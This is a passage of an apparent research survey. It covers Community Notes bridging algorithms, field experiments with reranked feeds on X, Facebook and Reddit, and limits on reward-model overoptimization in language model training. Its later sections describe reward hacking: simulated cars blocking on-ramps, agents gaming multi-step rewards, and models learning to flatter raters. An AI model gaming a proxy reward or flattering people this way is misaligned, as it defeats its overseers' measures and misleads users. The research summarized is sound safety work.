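*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them at some point, but later stopped displaying almost a third of those as more ratings came in. Laprevotte reports that X displays 9% of notes, an average of 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6% of the notes proposed on its platforms.

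X has tried to increase the supply of notes by letting AI systems write them, while people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since AI writers started in September 2025. One AI writer, which the team built, produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026, while its notes received 22% of the ratings.

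But more notes also compete for raters' attention. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. AI writers that waste few ratings can still get more notes published from that total, as the team's own writer has done, but they can't make people rate more.

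Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its evidence is at least as strong as that behind several notes X has already published. The evidence includes support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. A sample of Community Notes raters graded these about as highly as the notes that only X's rule published. For notes that both rules published, the proposed rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

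Some of the delay is deliberate. X's documentation, updated in March 2025, describes a wait of at least 30 minutes after a note qualifies, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. The wait reduces the number of notes that appear briefly and then vanish, but even three hours is a small part of the 26-hour average.

### What a displayed note changes

In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that seeing a note chosen by a bridging algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The bridging algorithm's notes were also rated more helpful than the alternatives, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 points among Democrats. A second survey in April 2022 found only a 26% reduction in agreement, so the first may overstate the advantage,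 although the two surveys used different tweets. In an A/B test, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

Later estimates of the effect on sharing are larger. Miller and colleagues cite one study that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared and another that found a 62% reduction in spread. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that researchers who had estimated a 61% reduction later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

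These results are compatible if the large estimates describe posts that get a note and the later finding describes misleading posts in general. Laprevotte reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Cutting the remaining 20% by 46% prevents about 9% of the total. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever have one displayed. If all posts with a proposed note were equally popular, notes would prevent little more than 1% of engagement with them. Notes do work on readers who see them, so their overall effect is limited by how few posts get one and how late it appears.

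Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims examined by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how many of the unflagged claims had no note written and how many had notes that failed to win agreement.

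A bridging rule might also change how people write and rate, since a contributor who wants a note published has to persuade the other side. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after Twitter adopted its bridging rule in February 2022. Contributors became less cleanly divided into two opposing camps (a measure of this division fell from 0.74 to 0.65), but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods, but other things also changed on Twitter during those months, so the study can't establish that the rule was the cause. Independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes written after the switch, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

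People who post misleading content show less sign of change. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that a note roughly doubles the odds that a user deletes the post. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable improvement in what those users posted afterwards.

Other platforms have adopted the approach anyway. Meta has replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of September 2026, it was also beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries but had not published notes there. Meta's *Community Notes* says that a note doesn't affect how widely a post can spread, so any reduction in spread has to come from readers' decisions. YouTube and TikTok have introduced similar features. YouTube describes its algorithm as bridging-based but has not published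 it, so outsiders can't study it the way they study X's.

### Controversial topics

Unlike a note, which corrects one post, a feed has to choose among posts on every subject. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied how bridging would rank 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

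Ranking items on different subjects by approval from both sides can push political content down. Suppose 30% of each side likes an average recipe, while even the fairest article about abortion is liked by 15% of one side and 12% of the other. Ranking by the lower rate puts every average recipe above the article. Users would see less hostility partly because they would see less politics, and a government under criticism might welcome the reduction in political content.

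The study suggests applying bridging within each topic. A platform could use engagement or users' requests to decide how much of the feed to give to abortion, then use bridging only to choose among articles about abortion. A fair article would then compete with partisan articles on the same topic instead of with recipes. Facebook's comment ranking avoided much of the problem because comments under the same post usually share a topic. Someone would still have to draw the boundaries between topics and set their shares, which brings back the question of legitimacy.

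Notes have a related problem, because X holds them all to the same threshold and agreement is harder to reach on some subjects. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that, in an extreme case, the system could end up choosing notes well only on trivial topics, though they had seen good notes on contentious political and health questions. X now also fits separate models to certain topics (X, 2025). These don't necessarily let more notes through, because a note that meets the general standard may have to wait if the model for its topic has too few ratings for a confident result.

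Requiring approval from people who usually disagree leaves some posts without a correction, but there is a good argument for accepting this. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) argues that notes with approval from diverse viewpoints contain information that might change people's minds. A note that only one side finds helpful may be true, but it is less likely to persuade the readers who believe the post. This argument is weaker for a feed, where people also want to read news and opinions that their opponents dislike.

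### Small groups and coordinated raters

Bridging can protect a minority better than a majority vote does. In the example, 10 raters stopped a note that 90 others supported, because the equations use each side's average and ignore its size. With the penalties restored, size matters somewhat, but the smaller side still has much more influence than it would have in a vote.

That protection doesn't extend to groups that the main scale doesn't capture. Wojcik and colleagues used a single factor because a second one barely improved predictions. Suppose 5% of raters on each side belong to a religious minority, and a note misstates their beliefs. If they all rate it 0 and everyone else rates it 1, both sides average 0.95, and the note easily passes in the unpenalized model, with an intercept of 0.55. More factors could detect the disagreement, but estimating them would take more ratings, which are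 already scarce. Filtering out raters who often disagree with the provisional labels could make the problem worse.

The influence of small groups also makes notes easier to suppress. In the example of note B, nine in ten raters on each side call it helpful. If three of the 10 raters on the smaller side switch to "not helpful", that side's average falls to 0.6 and the intercept to 0.35, so the note disappears. With two equally large sides, just over 10% of all raters would have to switch. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the helpful notes it targeted.

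The Columbia Journalism Review describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its followers to vote down a note correcting one of its claims. The note lost its helpful status after about 24 hours, though the timing doesn't prove that the followers caused this. The journal's researchers found at least twenty other such requests by this channel or another one.

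Getting a bad note published by the same means is harder, because accounts that always vote together end up with similar factors, and the model treats their support as coming from one viewpoint. To get around this, some accounts would first have to build a record of voting with the other side, and Laprevotte cites work showing that the algorithm can count such feigned agreement as real.

X's model for predicting which notes will lose their status accounts for sudden bursts of ratings, but it can only delay publication, so it can't stop a campaign that starts after a note appears. Another defense is to give some raters more weight. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, observe that the model used to estimate a note's quality gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for ideology. Their version also estimates each rater's quality,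 to reach decisions from fewer ratings and resist manipulation. Laprevotte's rule publishes a note only if it would still qualify after one more rating of maximum opposition from either side. Designers can require a wider margin, but then fewer notes pass.

In some countries, independent raters are hard to find. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, advises that before introducing notes in a country, the company consider whether civil society there is active and whether contributors can take part without fear. Where critics of the government stay silent, the ratings may show agreement among people who never disagreed.

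## Field experiments with reordered feeds

Most of the evidence on bridging comes from notes and comments, or from rankings that researchers calculated but never deployed. A stronger test is to change people's real feeds for weeks and then ask how they feel about their political opponents. Platforms can easily run such tests but publish few of the results, so researchers have found a way to run their own.

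### Changing a feed without the platform's help

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of about 35 posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension, a small program that users add to their browser, can intercept the batch before it reaches the page. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method for other researchers. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores them and returns them in a new order. The page then displays them as if they had come directly from X.

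Users wait only for the first batch of posts to be scored, because later batches load while they read. In the group's own experiment, the first load took about three seconds longer, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it. The control group's posts should go through the same process and come back in their original order, so that a slower page can't explain a difference between the groups.

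Moving a post down the feed is easier than moving one up, because the extension receives only the posts the platform has already selected. If the platform selected them based on engagement, few may be worth promoting. Researchers can get around this by inserting posts from other accounts or from other participants' feeds.

The method doesn't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. It also doesn't change the feeds of participants' friends, so what those friends share still depends on the platform's ranking. Like other experiments on individual users, these tests can't show how creators would adapt.

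### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, published in March 2026, reports the largest experiment of this kind. Jonathan Stray of UC Berkeley and dozens of colleagues used a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, during and after the American presidential campaign. They contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to find 9,386 who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. About two in seven participants kept the platforms' own rankings, and the rest were split evenly among five alternatives. Three of these came from a competition, and the team chose the other two.

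The team's own two rankings reorder posts and comments without adding or removing any. Uprank Bridging uses Jigsaw's classifiers to score each item for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, and sorts by the average. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracts points for hostile language:

score = B − ½M − ½T

B is the same average as before. M averages the scores for manipulative rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T averages those for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a heartfelt but angry post has B = 0.6, M = 0.5 and T = 0.3, and a dry explanation has B = 0.4, M = 0.1 and T = 0.1. The first ranking puts the angry post on top, 0.6 to 0.4, while the second favors the explanation, 0.3 to 0.2. On average, each ranking moved items by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places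 in a batch of 50.

Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the posts in a user's feed with ones that a language model rates as ideologically surprising, such as a post in which a Democratic politician rejects reparations for slavery. It also picks posts where the user would probably agree with the source but not the message, or with the message but not the source.

Diverse Approval replaces all posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues, chosen to appeal to both parties. A language model estimates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post must score at least 3 for both.

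Add News inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them from left-leaning sources, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, and matches the posts to topics the user has already seen. It doesn't remove any posts, and the ones it inserts make up at most 15% of what a user sees in a day.

The six months are the data collection period. The team's two rankings started on September 6 and the others in October, so participants had used the new rankings for three to four months when they answered the last survey in mid-January.

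### A small fall in polarization

The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Participants rated both parties' voters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and said how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The table shows effects relative to the control group, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Negative numbers mean less polarization, worse experiences or less time.

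| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | Reported experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
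| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations overall. This measure includes the thermometer gap, which fell by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The thermometer result is less certain than the overall result. On its own, it is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

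Only two of the five rankings, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had individually significant effects on polarization. But all five estimates point in the same direction, and the experiment was too small to establish which ranking works best. The comparison between the team's own two rankings suggests that promoting constructive posts works better when hostile posts are also demoted, but the difference could be due to chance.

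Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to the bridging used in Community Notes, and it had the smallest estimated effect. But it used a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would value, and its designers did not systematically check those predictions, so the result is weak evidence against bridging based on people's actual reactions.

Participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The questions covered meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing things that affected participants badly or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, so one of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization also made the feed less pleasant. In the project's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that experiences worsened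 because the team had no chance to refine the rankings with users, or because news about the other side is "a downer".

The team found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even with Add News, but general trust in other people rose slightly.

### More time on X, less on Facebook

Time spent reportedly fell on Facebook by about 7% of average desktop use and rose on X by about 11%. Across all three platforms, it fell by about 11 seconds a day, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

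The overall figures for time may not describe all five rankings, because they are almost identical to those the team reports for its own two rankings combined. A simple average of the five separate effects gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. This difference may arise because the other three rankings started about a month later and carry little weight in the statistical model. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so the claim that prosocial rankings increase use of X is true of some of them at most.

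Stray says the team doesn't know why X differed from the other two platforms. In *Another algorithm is possible*, the psychologist Tom Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, X could gain usage by showing less hostility, while Facebook would lose usage by making the same change.

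### Moving hostile posts down, and up

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) describes an earlier experiment on X, the one with the three-second delay, which changed less of the feed but targeted its changes more precisely. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political content. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and feeds stayed unchanged for the first three.

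A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

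People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). These intervals are wide, but opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which is reassuring. About three quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience, which makes it likely that few answered the way they thought the researchers wanted.

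Anger and sadness also fell by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by similar amounts when they saw more. These effects appeared in short surveys inside the feed but were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. The like rate was lower in the group that saw fewer hostile posts (4.15%) than in the control group (4.96%), so a larger study might show a drop in engagement.

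The 2.1 degrees can't be compared directly with the 1.5 degrees from Stray's experiment, because the first measures warmth toward the other party and the second measures the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. In Stray's data the gap narrowed partly because people felt cooler toward their own party, although neither the change toward their own party nor the change toward the other was statistically significant separately.

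### Large changes to feeds that left polarization alone

Meta and outside academics tested changes to Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. In one experiment, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), they gave some users chronological feeds for three months. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Chronological order therefore reduced time spent by about a fifth. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) notes that some of the lost time went to TikTok and YouTube.

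On Facebook, chronological order cut uncivil posts by 43% but increased political content by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Political knowledge, affective polarization and other attitudes did not change significantly.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This reduced political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, but again had no significant effect on polarization. It also reduced participants' knowledge of the news, because reshares include a good deal of reliable reporting.

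*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) tested the idea that people become hostile because they mostly hear from their own side. For 23,377 users, the researchers reduced the share of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54% to 36%. Most of the replacement posts came from neutral sources, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The intervention had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

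Meta helped design these studies but had no right to block the results. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said the company had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence, but he also called the work rigorous.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that X's ranking had a political effect, though not on polarization. They needed no extension to change the feed because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks.

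Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

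Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative content, which led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This is one possible explanation for Meta's null results, since a chronological feed still draws on the accounts that users followed under the old ranking. However, only about a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently because they already differed from the other participants.

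### Why the results differ

The studies differ most obviously in what the researchers changed. Chronological order, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources affect hostile content only indirectly. Uncivil posts made up about 3.2% of Facebook feeds, so the 43% cut removed only about 1.4 percentage points of what people saw. On X, Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten percentage points. The contrast is large, although the two definitions of hostility differ and the X participants had unusually political feeds. Stray also attributes the different results mainly to the choice of algorithms. He thinks people need bridge-building posts from the other side, rather than simply more posts from it.

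A laboratory experiment supports the idea that the choice of ranking matters, because it kept everything else the same. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, had 500 Americans vote on 72 short arguments about six topics. They then showed 1,000 others three posts on each topic and asked for their beliefs before and after. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* lists the five ways of choosing the posts:

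- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both liberals and conservatives
- by how much a post was expected to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), posts chosen by approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated those posts as more insightful. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and the accuracy-based ranking improved factual judgments. But the effects varied greatly by topic, and neither alternative was always better. The experiment can't confirm the thermometer results, because it measured agreement in beliefs immediately after a tiny feed, and people can agree more about a policy without liking each other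 more.

A short experiment could understate or overstate the lasting effect of a new feed. Some researchers on the Meta studies suggest that three months may be too short to undo years of habits. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, but it could fade as people get used to the new feed. Stray's experiment makes it less likely that the effect would disappear completely, but it used different rankings.

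It's also unclear whether X accounts for most of the effect on polarization. When Stray's team left out everyone who had used X before the change, the effect fell to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. When they left out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, it stayed at 0.027.

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. The Facebook study by Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect, but it could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The overall effect in Stray's experiment is less than a quarter of that, so the Facebook study could have missed an effect as small as Stray's.

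### How much a small effect matters

A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person of average polarization from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Stray's team points out that the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of growth. This comparison illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't show that feeds caused the growth or that new rankings would reverse it.

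Other ways to reduce polarization, such as a conversation or a video, lower the gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but most happen only once and their effects tend to wear off, while a ranking can reach every user every day. Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". That goes beyond the data, because his team surveyed people only while the new rankings were running.

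He also expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then cover phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. The first reason is the most straightforward, because desktop use in the experiment averaged only about ten minutes a day. The other two depend on how millions of people would respond, and creators might instead learn to write hostile posts that the classifiers score well.

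Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, choose or create feeds of this kind. That would bring the rankings to phones and let friends use them together. But people who choose a less hostile feed may already be less hostile than others, so researchers would still need to assign feeds at random to measure the effect.

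## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimized

The rankings in those experiments gave the feed new goals. A company can also keep its existing metric and optimize for it less strongly. This helps if mild optimization mostly brings real improvements, while strong optimization mostly exploits flaws in the metric.

Most research on this idea concerns language models. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. Suppose a chatbot writes four answers to a question and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. That answer is probably better than average. If the chatbot writes a million answers, the reward model is more likely to have badly overrated the top one.

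### Distance from a reference model

To limit optimization, developers need a measure of how far it has gone. They usually use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probability P(x) that the optimized model gives an answer x with the probability Q(x) under a reference model:

KL = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum covers all possible answers, and the divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when the two models are identical. If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and the optimized model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

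A KL penalty makes distance costly during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as

average reward − β × KL

The reference is often the model before reinforcement learning, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to it. This is meant to keep the model's answers near the kinds on which the reward model is reliable. Early stopping is simpler, since the developer ends training before the model has moved too far from the reference.

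Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand, so choosing a small n limits the optimization.

### Where the true score peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens without such limits. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized language models against these proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

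The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a describes the early benefit of optimization, and b describes the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

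An invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.2 shows the shape of the curve for best-of-n.

| Samples n | Distance d | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this case, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at about 1,400 samples, but 16 samples already give 79% of the maximum gain. Best-of-n is hard to overdo here because the true score falls slowly at first after the peak, and losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples, which nobody will draw.

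Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n, because each training step starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues also found that it needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A KL limit that suits one method can therefore be wrong for the other.

In the same experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. For a given distance from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

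Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also reduced the damage, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Another option is to collect new feedback and retrain the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds b × d × log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows the damage but helps less with each round.

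### What later work revised

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score, that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows roughly as

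√ min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, the data can't support further optimization. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The gain also grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The tests covered best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers, but not actual reinforcement learning or human judges.

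In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that uniform limits are worthwhile. They expect systems that optimize less strongly while in use to perform significantly worse, because the limit restricts good plans as well as bad ones. The invented case shows a similar loss, since stopping at four samples gives up almost half of the possible gain. The researchers also discuss limiting how far ahead outcomes count in a system's training. In a 2025 experiment, combining this limit with approval of individual steps prevented language model agents from gaming their reward through multi-step plans.

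### Finding the stopping point

A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when to stop, because that score keeps rising after the true score has peaked. A guess based on an earlier model may also be wrong. If b is really 0.25 instead of 0.2, the best number of samples falls from about 1,400 to about 150, but a developer who still uses 1,400 loses only 6% of the possible gain.

The same mistake can do much more harm in reinforcement learning, where the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1. If a = 1 and b is estimated at 0.2, the predicted peak is at a distance d of about 55. If b is actually 0.25, the gain peaks at about 20 and has fallen to zero by 55.

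So developers have to measure the true goal during training, for example by asking people to judge answers from several stages. This may still miss the failures that matter most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that deliberate manipulation of a metric is hard to observe at low levels of optimization, because a system has to be capable enough to attempt it. Human judgments are also a proxy. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want. If people prefer flattery, stopping when their approval peaks will still produce a system that flatters them.

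### Rare errors that a KL penalty barely registers

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely. They treat the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Extreme values are practically impossible in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but occasionally occur in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial returns.

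Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. An optimized model that writes this answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 10 points. Users gain nothing, because the other 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, about a thirtieth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. If errors were normally distributed, an error of 10,000 standard deviations would be so improbable that producing one once in a thousand answers would require a divergence of about 50,000 nats.

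Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, there are always models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, though training won't necessarily find them. They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for inputs that one of the reward models overrated, using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

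Kwa and colleagues prove that when a proxy's errors are light-tailed, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but only if the errors are unrelated to true quality. In practice, they probably are related. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of relationship explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall.

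A cap on the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, because no answer can earn 10,000 points. But a cap can hide differences that matter. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Penalizing large changes more heavily

In the example, the optimized model writes the worthless answer a thousand times as often as the reference model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of such ratios over the optimized model's behavior, and here it is only 0.006. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios themselves and subtracts 1, and here it is about 1.0.

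They define a good proxy as one that correlates with the true goal under some base policy, meaning the system's ordinary behavior before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a worse result on the true goal than the base policy does. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But cars optimized for average speed learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

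The researchers prove a lower limit on the change in the true goal. With r as the correlation under the base policy, and both changes in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true goal must improve by at least 0.375. If χ² is 4, the right side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing.

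An advantage of this approach is that r can be measured before optimization starts, for example with a survey about the existing product. But the bound guarantees almost nothing for weak proxies. At a correlation of 0.2, like that of the survey predictions discussed earlier, the right side is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds 98% of √χ², and the gain can never exceed √χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues make a second change for systems that take many steps. They penalize differences from the base policy in the situations a system reaches as well as in its actions there, because a penalty on individual actions can miss small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The table shows true scores, where higher is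 better.

| Task | No limit | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot answers | 9.16 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | — |

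Any of these penalties was far better than none. The new one made a large difference for glucose but hardly any for chatbot answers. Each chatbot answer is a single step, so the two kinds of penalty differ there only in their formula for divergence. The new penalty could matter more for assistants that hold long conversations or use tools. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true score, so a developer without that score might do worse.

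### Quantilizers and ensembles

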